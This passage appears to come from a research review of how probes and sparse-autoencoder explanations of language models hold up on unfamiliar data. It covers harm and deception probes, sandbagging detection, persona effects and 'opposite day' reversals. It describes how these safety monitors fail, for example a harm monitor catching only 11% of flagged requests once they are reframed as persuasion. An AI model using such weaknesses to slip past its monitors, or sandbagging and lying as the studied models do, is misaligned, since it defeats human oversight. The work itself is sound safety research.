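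They then fitted probes on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and one of two collections of harmful prompts, and tested them on three new collections. The probes correctly classified 79 to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, another harmless collection, but detected only 0 to 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4 to 43% of those in AdvBench. In the Gemma and Llama families, the probes on the larger model missed more harmful prompts. Probes on the first or middle layer also failed, as did probes on models without instruction tuning.

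To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues first compared them with classifiers that only count words or short sequences of words. These classifiers were 84 to 100% accurate on held-out data, mostly above 95%. The harmful and harmless collections therefore differ enough in wording that high accuracy doesn't require recognizing harm. This doesn't show that the probes used the same words, and the comparison did not cover the new collections.

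In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o then rephrased the rewrites without changing their meaning, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless. The form of the sentence was enough to trigger most of the false alarms. The training data contained few, if any, harmless requests in that form, so the probes could rely on the form and still make few errors in training.

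Some of the rewrites may have been odd. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to use similar-sounding replacements and suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which could leave other suspicious words in place. But they also tested the probes on natural sentences that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and the probes flagged 40 to 80% of those.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each request was safe, they answered correctly 96.5 to 100% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. That is plausible, but the models do further computation when asked the question. The activations that the probe reads, after the request alone, may not yet contain a clean harm feature. In a plot of those activations, harmful requests and their harmless rewrites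 fell in the same clusters, but harm could be encoded in a direction along which the activations vary too little for the plot to show it.

### Shifted thresholds and failed directions

A probe produces a score, which counts as a detection if it is above a chosen threshold. Each of the new collections was entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so accuracy on it only measures how many scores fall on one side of the threshold. If every score dropped by the same amount, accuracy on HarmBench could fall to zero even though harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would then restore the probe's accuracy. AUROC would stay high in this case because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, but Wang and colleagues report only accuracy.

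A small example shows how the two kinds of failure are related. Suppose a probe adds 2 points if a request is harmful and 3 if it has the form of the harmful training requests, and flags any total above 2.5.

| Which requests have the form | Harmful score | Harmless score | What the probe flags | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful ones (training) | 5 | 0 | all the harmful ones | 1 |
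| None | 2 | 0 | nothing | 1 |
| All | 5 | 3 | everything | 1 |
| Only the harmless ones | 2 | 3 | all the harmless ones | 0 |

A new threshold fixes the second and third cases, but no threshold can fix the last, where the direction ranks the examples in the wrong order. The direction is the same mixture of harm and form in every row. A high AUROC on new data therefore doesn't prove that a probe has isolated harm, since form may not vary in that data.

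The harmless rewrites correspond to the third row. The probes flagged most of them but may still have scored the original requests higher. The experiment therefore shows that form affects the score, but not that the ranking failed.

For the new datasets, comparing the false positive rate on Dolly with the detection rate on harmful prompts gives a rough check of how the probes rank prompts. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10% of Dolly's harmless prompts and none of HarmBench's harmful ones, so a tenth of the harmless prompts scored higher than every harmful prompt. Moving the threshold would not change that order. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's prompts than of Dolly's.

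If harmful and harmless scores both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, one pair of rates is enough to estimate the AUROC. With $h$ for the share of harmful prompts flagged, $f$ for the share of harmless ones and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(h)-\Phi^{-1}(f)}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

The table applies this to five of the combinations.

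| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly flagged | AdvBench flagged | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 41.7% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 36.2% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTailsEval | 18.6% | 12.1% | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 1.2% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.4% | 0.23 |

The best of the 14 combinations is about 0.73. The assumption of equal spread is crude, but these figures make it very unlikely that a better threshold would bring accuracy back to 98%. The ranking also got worse, and in some cases it seems to have reversed. One likely reason is that Alpaca consists mostly of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions of questions. A probe fitted on that pair could learn to flag questions, and then label AdvBench's harmful prompts harmless because they are instructions.

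Other studies show the two failures separately. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a monitor whose AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when requests were reworded, so its ranking hardly changed. Its main weakness was the threshold. Of the harmful requests that it flagged in plain wording, it flagged only 11% once they were framed as attempts at persuasion.

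*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that the ranking itself gets worse on unfamiliar data. It fitted probes on 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The best type of probe averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on the left-out dataset, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. This loss is much smaller than the estimates for Wang and colleagues' probes, which were fitted on only two datasets. The models and data differ, but a smaller loss is what one would expect if varied training data makes any single accidental cue less useful.

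### A new model or a new dataset

Activations can also differ from those a probe was fitted on because the network has changed. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models. He then applied them, unchanged, to two models derived from each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

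The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, so vocabulary is a poor shortcut. A classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.73 on kinds of prompt it had not been fitted on, while the probes reached 0.88 to 0.93.

Further training rotated the direction from the mean activation on harmless prompts to the mean activation on harmful ones by 17 to 35 degrees. Directions for unrelated properties, such as which group a prompt came from, rotated by similar amounts. The probes' AUROC on XSTest still changed by no more than 0.03 in any successor. A probe's score depends only on the component of the activations along its weights, so rotation into other directions doesn't change it.

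Changing the dataset hurt the probes' performance more than changing the model did. On OR-Bench prompts, the same probes reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. Tsatsos also set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, but it caught 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's. These probes were fitted on all of XSTest, and scores tend to be more extreme on training examples than on new ones, so some of that drop may come from overfitting rather than the change of dataset.

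At their default threshold, the probes caught 59 to 81% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound alarming. With a stricter threshold, the probes would raise fewer of these false alarms but miss more of the harmful prompts. OR-Bench's own moderation process determined which prompts counted as harmful, so a few of the apparent mistakes may be disagreements about labels.

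Tsatsos's probes and those of Wang and colleagues both respond partly to the appearance of harm. The XSTest pairs reduced this problem on XSTest itself, but the probes did much worse on OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts, which were produced by a different method.

### Components that carry over

If a probe ranks new data poorly, the network may have no general feature for the probe to find, or the probe may have mixed a general feature with others. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to distinguish these possibilities for deception in Llama-3.1-8B.

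A probe fitted on role-play scenarios in which the model answers honestly or deceptively was tested on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.706 for concealing insider trading in a report, 0.874 for concealing it when asked to confirm, and 0.606 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

Next, Yoo and Skapars computed the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Probes fitted on each new dataset using only these components reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the components held enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers.

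Yoo and Skapars then refitted the probe on role-play using only some of the components. They chose these with a search that started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved performance on the new dataset. The search stopped after an average of 15 components for the reports, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. The table shows AUROC for the two harder datasets.

| Probe | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
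|---|---|---|
| Fitted on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Fitted on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Fitted on role-play, components chosen with the new dataset's labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Fitted on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Every row used the same network and activations, and only the probe changed. Restricting what the probe could use nearly closed the gap, so the fault was in the simple classifier on top, as it was with the earlier network that stored shape and ground separately. Like whitening, this restriction changes only what the classifier relies on.

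The third row is better evidence for this than the last row, because a probe fitted on sandbagging examples might separate them by some quirk of that dataset. The third row's weights come entirely from role-play, so the chosen components must differ between honest and deceptive answers in the same way in both datasets. The two datasets may still share some feature other than deception.

But the search used labelled examples from the dataset the probe was supposed to generalise to, and someone trying to detect a new kind of deception would not have such labels. Yoo and Skapars scored each choice on held-out examples, which guards against choices that did well by chance but not against components that suit that one dataset. They call the result an upper bound.

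Simple rules for choosing components without those labels failed. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe worked no better than the full activations, and those with the most variance fell well short on both harder datasets. Yoo and Skapars did better by having a language model read the examples at the two extremes of each component, describe the contrast between them, and rate how well that contrast would apply elsewhere. The 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap for the reports but only 25% for sandbagging. This suggests that a description can help predict which components will carry over, though the evidence comes from one layer of one model and one training set.

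Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested probes on a role-play dataset instead, using the same language model. They trained five probes on pairs of examples with identical answers, one preceded by an instruction to be honest and the other by an instruction to be deceptive. The best AUROC was perfect on held-back pairs and 0.992 on a similarly built dataset, where only the background information makes an answer deceptive. On role-play, where the answers themselves differ, the best AUROC was 0.706.

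The format of the data thus mattered a great deal, but model size may matter too. In earlier work, a similar probe on a 70B Llama model scored 0.964 on the same role-play data. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that scale explains the difference, but they did not test a larger model.

In most of these datasets, a prompt leads the model to lie. *Did you lie?* also tested detectors on 13 models that had learned to lie through training. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on prompted lies, where the detectors had improved as the models became more capable.

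### Whether a latent carries over better

A sparse autoencoder's latents might avoid the problem because they are not fitted to one labelled dataset. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared how well latents and ordinary probes detect whether a model can answer a question. They used an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 with 131,000 latents. They selected the latents that best indicated answerability on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions, some of which the passage does not answer. They fitted the probes on the same examples.

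On further SQuAD examples, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. Both had mixed results on other data. Both did well on equations, where a question is unanswerable if a variable has no value. A few latents did about as well as the probe on another set of passages. Some latents did fairly well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions.

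At one layer, Heindrich and colleagues found latents that worked on the harder datasets of yes-or-no questions and celebrities, but these were not the latents chosen using SQuAD examples. The researchers suspect feature splitting, which would leave each latent suited to a certain kind of question. Combining several of the chosen latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on other data it did no better than the best single latent.

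So choosing a latent with labelled examples has much the same weakness as fitting a probe. The choice depends on whatever distinguishes those examples, even though the dictionary came from other data. When the researchers chose latents with the yes-or-no questions instead, results on other datasets could get considerably worse. The unanswerable questions in that dataset came from pairing passages with questions from similar examples, so they covered only one way a question can be unanswerable.

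*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents in several difficult settings, including data whose inputs differed from the training data. These probes sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results.

### When the labels change too

A probe's score sometimes falls partly because the meaning of the label has changed. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, looked for a general representation of how well someone writes in a foreign language. They used 6,049 texts from nine collections in seven languages, each with a level on the common European scale from A1 to C2. They fitted five types of probe on seven models and measured agreement with the official levels by a weighted kappa,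 where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

The probes averaged 0.587 on held-back texts from the same nine collections. When the researchers left a whole collection out of the fitting and tested on it, the average was 0.379, about 35% lower. Linear probes and probes that can draw curved boundaries both failed.

Levels differed greatly between collections. In the Italian collection, all but 2 of 806 texts were at B1 or below, while in one of the English collections only 1 of 488 was below B1. A probe that detected which collection a text came from could therefore narrow down its level without measuring how well it was written, but this would not help it rank texts within a single new collection.

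For comparison, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan fitted a classifier that used only text length, average sentence length and average word length. Its score also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336. This classifier did not use the activations, so some of the fall in the probes' score must have causes outside them. Raters set the levels in some collections, while another used the level of the learner's course, so "B1" may not mean quite the same thing everywhere. But the probes' lead over this classifier also shrank, from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what the activations had seemed to add did not carry over to a new collection.

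### A concept vector for horses, made without horses

The same question arises when researchers use a probe's direction to explain a network rather than monitor it. They often take the probe's high accuracy as evidence that this direction, called a concept vector, represents the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this assumption with ResNet50, a standard image network, and 148 kinds of object.

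For horses, they first fitted an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on more pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. Finally, they fitted a second probe using those 50 mistakes as its examples of "horse", so none of its fitting data contained a horse. Averaged over all 148 objects, probes fitted this way were still 74% accurate at finding the real object, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones.

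The two vectors were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a cosine of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. However, some of the similarity comes from their method, because they chose the 50 mistakes for their high scores on the first vector. Some of those pictures may also have shown something that resembles a horse, such as another four-legged animal. The experiment is convincing evidence that accuracy alone can't validate a concept vector, but it doesn't measure exactly how much of the vector is spurious.

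They also replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones that did not contain the object. Ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports their conclusion more directly, although a pasted background may also make the object harder for the network to recognise.

They fitted another kind of probe using an outline of each object, rewarding the probe for responding inside it. These probes were the least accurate on ordinary pictures, at 63%, but they lost much less accuracy than the others on random backgrounds, scoring 59%. A version that ignored the object's position scored 73% on ordinary pictures and 61% on random backgrounds, so even the best probes were far from reliable without the usual background.

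More training pictures improved the probes that learn a boundary, but not the vectors computed by subtracting averages. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach barely changes the average, but a fitted boundary can move to accommodate it.

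## Do explanations of features stay true on unfamiliar data?

Researchers can count a probe's mistakes on new labeled data, but they rarely test explanations of a network's internal parts this way, such as a description of what a latent represents.

An explanation can become false in three ways. The latent may stop responding to what its label names. The new activations may lie in directions that the dictionary covers poorly. Or the network may use the same direction for something else.

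### A neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning that an explanation based on one dataset may not hold on another. The paper examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly asked what a song means. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described dated events, such as an air battle in September 1940. In novels, they were about people taking documents or business cards out of a briefcase or pocket. Any one of these datasets, viewed alone, would have supported a confident label for the neuron.

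Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences from four collections. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets containing the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. The average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections. Random directions in the activation space produced patterns just as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear pattern in the sentences that most activate a direction is poor evidence that the network uses that direction.

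Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from one edge of the region and resemble one another, whatever the direction encodes. Some directions had a more stable meaning. In 27% of the neuron-word pairs tested in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. About 6% of pairs had the same trend in both collections, roughly twice the share expected if the two were unrelated.

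Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar problem with explanations that replace part of a network with something simpler. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They then simplified the models' attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier positions to use, by keeping only four dimensions of the relevant representations. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified models made nearly all the same predictions as the full ones. On unfamiliar patterns, the full models still did almost perfectly, but the simplified ones often made different predictions.

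Someone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated the real one. A different simplification, which let the network attend to just one earlier position, would have led them to overestimate it, because the simplified version did slightly better than the real network on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between the simplified and original versions of larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

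### The same sentence in two alphabets

Language models now label most latents by reading the inputs that activate each one most and writing a short description. Testing these labels requires inputs that look different but mean the same thing. Serbian is unusually suitable because its speakers write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one to the other.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added a reworded version of each. He ran them through Gemma-3-27B, using publicly available autoencoders for each of its 62 layers. For each pair of texts, he calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one.

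Many latents do respond to meaning. English sentences and their reworded Russian translations had an average overlap of 0.39 in active latents, even though the language, alphabet and wording all differed. The overlap for unrelated sentences was 0.13. If each text activates 15 latents, which is typical of these autoencoders, the translated pairs share about eight and unrelated sentences share three or four. When only the alphabet of a Serbian sentence changed, the overlap was 0.73.

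Karne then selected latents that were active on both the English sentence and the reworded Russian one, and whose labels described a topic rather than a language or style. If such a label is right, the latent should also be active on the Serbian versions. The table shows how often, in percent, the latent was inactive on them.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
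|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the latents failed to activate on Serbian text about four times as often as on reworded English. One latent was labeled "Olympic athletes", with no mention of language or script, but it was active on three forms of a sentence about a Polish skier and not on the Serbian Cyrillic form.

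The fourfold difference is an upper bound, because each latent was selected for responding to both an English and a Russian version of the sentence. Karne notes that this favours those two languages. The comparison between alphabets doesn't have this problem. The two Serbian versions have the same words and meaning, yet at layer 53 the latents missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. At layer 16 there was no clear difference.

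The order of the miss rates matches how common each form is online. English accounts for 40 to 45% of web pages, Russian for 6 or 7% and Serbian for under 0.3%, and Serbians seem to use the Latin alphabet more than Cyrillic. A latent for Olympic athletes is learned from text in which the topic nearly always appears in a common language and alphabet, so the latent may depend partly on that language and alphabet. This explanation is plausible, but Karne did not test it by varying the training data.

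It's also unclear whether these failures come from the autoencoder or the network. These latents stay at zero until their input passes a learned threshold, so a feature that the network encodes only slightly more weakly in Cyrillic could look absent. A more general latent might also activate instead, as in absorption. And these autoencoders allow only 10 to 20 active latents at a time, far below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found best for two smaller models. Karne found similar overlaps with other settings, but a less sparse dictionary might still miss fewer sentences.

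### Silence on familiar text

Latents can also fail to activate on text that closely resembles the text that activates them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and had it write ten more like them. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activate it.

They tested an autoencoder with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 that scored high on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. The new passages might have been poor imitations, so human judges compared those that had failed to activate a latent with the original ones. The judges rated 79% of them "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating passages.

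This method tests a latent against its own examples rather than a written label. Tian and colleagues chose this approach after an early trial in which they added automatic descriptions to the prompt. The new passages then activated the latents less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. A label can therefore be broader than what activates the latent, even before the data changes.

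Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, and the same trend appeared in seven autoencoder designs. Allowing more latents to be active at once raised sensitivity. The true averages may be lower or higher, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that needed a long context, which removed 79% of the sample in the widest dictionaries.

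### How far the dictionary is from the new data

A label describes one latent, but new data can also affect the dictionary as a whole. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures this by comparing the directions the new activations lie along with those the dictionary favours.

Let $h$ be the activations for one input. The matrix $M=\mathbb E[hh^\top]$ records how strongly the activations run along each direction, on average over a dataset. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$ are the average squared activations along its $d$ main directions. The strongest $r$ of these directions form the active subspace. Write $\Pi_{\mathrm{ID}}$ for the projector onto that subspace on familiar data, $\Pi_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ for the one on new data, and $\Pi_{\mathrm{dec}}$ for the projector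 onto the $r$ directions that the dictionary's latents favour most. The faithfulness gap is

$$\Delta(\Pi_{\mathrm{dec}})=\|\Pi_{\mathrm{OOD}}-\Pi_{\mathrm{dec}}\|_F$$

where the double bars mean squaring every entry of the difference, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The gap is zero when the two subspaces coincide. If each consists of a single direction and the angle between them is $\theta$, the gap is $\sqrt2\,\sin\theta$.

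Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. The first applies to a dictionary that fits the familiar data, so that $\Pi_{\mathrm{dec}}$ equals $\Pi_{\mathrm{ID}}$:

$$\Delta(\Pi_{\mathrm{ID}})\le\frac{2}{\gamma_{\mathrm{ID}}}\,\|M_{\mathrm{OOD}}-M_{\mathrm{ID}}\|_F$$

Here $\gamma_{\mathrm{ID}}=\lambda_r-\lambda_{r+1}$ measures how clearly the active directions stand out from the rest on familiar data. A small change in the activations can open a large gap only if the active directions were poorly defined on familiar data. The gap can also stay at zero when the activations change a lot. If every activation doubled, for example, $M$ would change a great deal, but the directions would stay the same.

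The second bound links the gap to lost information. Let $L(\Pi)$ be the average squared length of whatever part of the new activations the projector $\Pi$ removes. No subspace with $r$ dimensions loses less than the active one, so only the excess over $L(\Pi_{\mathrm{OOD}})$ is avoidable:

$$\frac{\gamma_{\mathrm{OOD}}}{2}\,\Delta^2\;\le\;L(\Pi_{\mathrm{dec}})-L(\Pi_{\mathrm{OOD}})\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

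The eigenvalues here come from the new data. If the new active directions are well defined, any gap causes some loss, which is at most proportional to the square of the gap.

In a two-dimensional example, the new activations have an average square of 9 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular direction. A dictionary that keeps only the first direction has an average squared error of 1. If its direction is off by 30 degrees, $\Delta^2$ is 0.5, and both bounds give an excess error of $(9-1)/2\times0.5=2$, which raises the total from 1 to 3.

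In practice, this applies less exactly to a real dictionary. The dictionaries that Lim and colleagues trained have 32 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, so their directions would normally span the whole space. The gap therefore shows which directions the latents favour, not which ones they cannot represent. Also, $L$ measures the loss from projecting onto $r$ directions, not the error of the full autoencoder.

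### Rotating and refitting the dictionary

Lim and colleagues also propose a correction that needs only about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new data. Its first step rotates the dictionary. Let $W_{\mathrm{ID}}$ be the original dictionary, with one column per latent, and let the columns of $U_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and $U_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ be the $r$ directions that the dictionary favours and that the new data use. The rotated dictionary is

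$$\widetilde W=U_{\mathrm{OOD}}\;T\;U_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}\,W_{\mathrm{ID}}$$

Read from right to left, this formula expresses each latent's direction in terms of the old favoured directions, rotates it by $T$, and expresses the result in terms of the new ones. Many choices of $T$ would close the gap, and the method uses the one that keeps the dictionary closest to the original.

The second step adjusts each latent's direction so that the dictionary rebuilds the new activations well. It is an ordinary least-squares fit, with penalties for moving far from the rotated dictionary or out of the new active subspace. Neither step changes the encoder, the part of the autoencoder that computes how active each latent is, so every latent responds to the same inputs as strongly as before.

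Lim and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the 32 latents it ranked as most important and measuring how far the model's score for its prediction fell. A larger fall means that the explanation includes parts the model uses. The table gives this measure for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The middle column shows the best method that involves further training.

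| Model and new data | Original | Best with training | Rotated and refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, recent web text | 1.017 | 1.476 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2 Small, financial filings | 1.025 | 1.542 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2 Small, prompts that induce false answers | 0.737 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, recent web text | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.828 | 1.297 | 1.652 |
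| Pythia-1.4B, prompts that induce false answers | 1.021 | 1.530 | 1.693 |

The correction took under three seconds per model, while full retraining took between 39 minutes and about four hours. The correction's lead was smaller with sparse autoencoders, and retraining narrowly beat it on one of the six combinations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested, the score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

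A test of the separate steps in GPT-2 Small, using the prompts that induce false answers, suggests that these gains do not confirm that the gap was the problem.

| Dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Closing the gap completely made the explanation much worse. Refitting alone improved the explanation, even though most of the gap remained. A small gap therefore doesn't make an explanation faithful, although the rotation evidently helps as a starting point for the refit.

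A bound on reconstruction also can't establish that a label still holds. Dorrell's latent that responded to beaches on web pages and to indentation in code would still respond to both after the correction, because the encoder is the same, but its direction, and so its effect on the model's output, may have changed. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the activations doesn't guarantee the same meaning. In one of their examples, GPT-2 should complete a sentence with "American". The same three latents, equally active, pushed GPT-2's output away from nationalities before the correction and towards them after it. The new directions may well be more accurate, but anyone who had labelled these latents by the words they promote would have to relabel them.

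*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) likewise argues that training for reconstruction gives no explicit guarantee about how latents behave on other data. Even on familiar pictures from Imagenette, a small photograph collection, the best combinations of latents reached detection F1 scores of only 0.897 for one design and 0.752 for another. A linear classifier on the network's own activations reached 0.998, though it had the advantage of labels.

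### Opposite day

The remaining possibility is that the latents and directions still cover the activations, but the network uses a direction differently. Lampinen and colleagues found an example in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and followed each with both possible answers. From the activations at the word "Yes" or "No", they fitted a probe that separated true answers from false ones. For a question $q$ with true answer $a^+$ and false answer $a^-$, the margin is the difference between the probe's two scores,

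$$\phi(q,a^+)-\phi(q,a^-)$$

added up over all questions. It is positive when true answers score higher.

They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. They followed this with two example exchanges, and in one of them the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on new science questions became negative, so false answers scored as true. A direction for ethics also reversed, and both results appeared again in Qwen3 14B.

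Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the first probe had found something closer to the answer the model is expected to give. Developers train chat models to answer truthfully, so in ordinary use the expected answer and the true one are almost always the same. A probe fitted on ordinary questions can't distinguish the two, and opposite day breaks the correlation between them. The probes that had learned association instead of truth failed in the same way when the word "not" was added.

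They also used a similar remedy, fitting a new probe on ordinary questions together with opposite-day versions, so that the expected answer no longer predicted the true one. They tested this probe on longer conversations that someone else had written as if Gemma had taken part. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

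The new probe still worked on general questions at the end of both conversations. On questions about each conversation's topic, its margin became negative again. For example, an answer that claimed conscious experience now scored as more factual than one that denied it. People can dispute whether the claim of conscious experience is false, which is partly why the researchers included the chakras conversation.

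Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. Its accuracy on general facts was 99% at the start and 95% after either conversation. On the chakra questions it fell from 78% to zero, and on the consciousness questions from 86% to 36%. These percentages suggest small sets, perhaps around 20 questions each. So the second probe may still have picked up what the model would say, in a form that survives an explicit instruction to reverse every answer, since the examples that Lampinen and colleagues added broke the correlation in only one way.

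They interpret the reversals as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A science fiction story about people living inside the sun had very little effect, perhaps because the model had presented it openly as fiction. The reversals were weaker in the 12B version of Gemma and mostly absent in the 4B version, so larger models don't seem to be less prone to them.

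A change in a direction's meaning also matters to anyone using it to control a model. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, just before the answer, that made Gemma say "yes" more often when added in an empty conversation. Adding it after the chakras conversation made Gemma say "no" more often. Adding it after the consciousness conversation still produced more "yes" answers, so a successful test in one long conversation is weak evidence that a direction will work in another.

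### Does a role change what the model treats as true?

Later experiments gave different results on how far such changes go. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. They scored false statements that the figure would have believed, such as the idea, held in Darwin's time, that light travels through an ether. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

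When a prompt described the character, the model stayed in role every time it was asked who it was, but its truth scores barely changed. The prompt did have some effect, because it raised the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed relative to other falsehoods on the same topics. Further training on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by 0.05, and more thorough character training raised them by 0.12. The largest change was in a model that had become broadly harmful after narrow further training, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Its scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

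Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found much larger effects from a one-line prompt. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, and measured how directions for different concepts lined up. The cosine between the direction from "conservative" to "liberal" and the direction from "bad" to "good" was 0.39 under the liberal persona, −0.47 under the conservative persona, and close to zero with no persona.

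They also trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial examples, without any persona, then applied them to disputed statements. The probes' ratings leaned towards whichever side the model was role-playing, as did those of classifiers built from sparse autoencoder latents.

These changes seem to come from correlations in the training text. Kozlowski and colleagues trained one set of simple word embeddings on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails, and another on conservative ones. The differences between the two sets correlated with the differences between the two personas, at an average of 0.64 across eight language models. A language model learns from both kinds of text, and the persona appears to determine which set of associations its representations follow.

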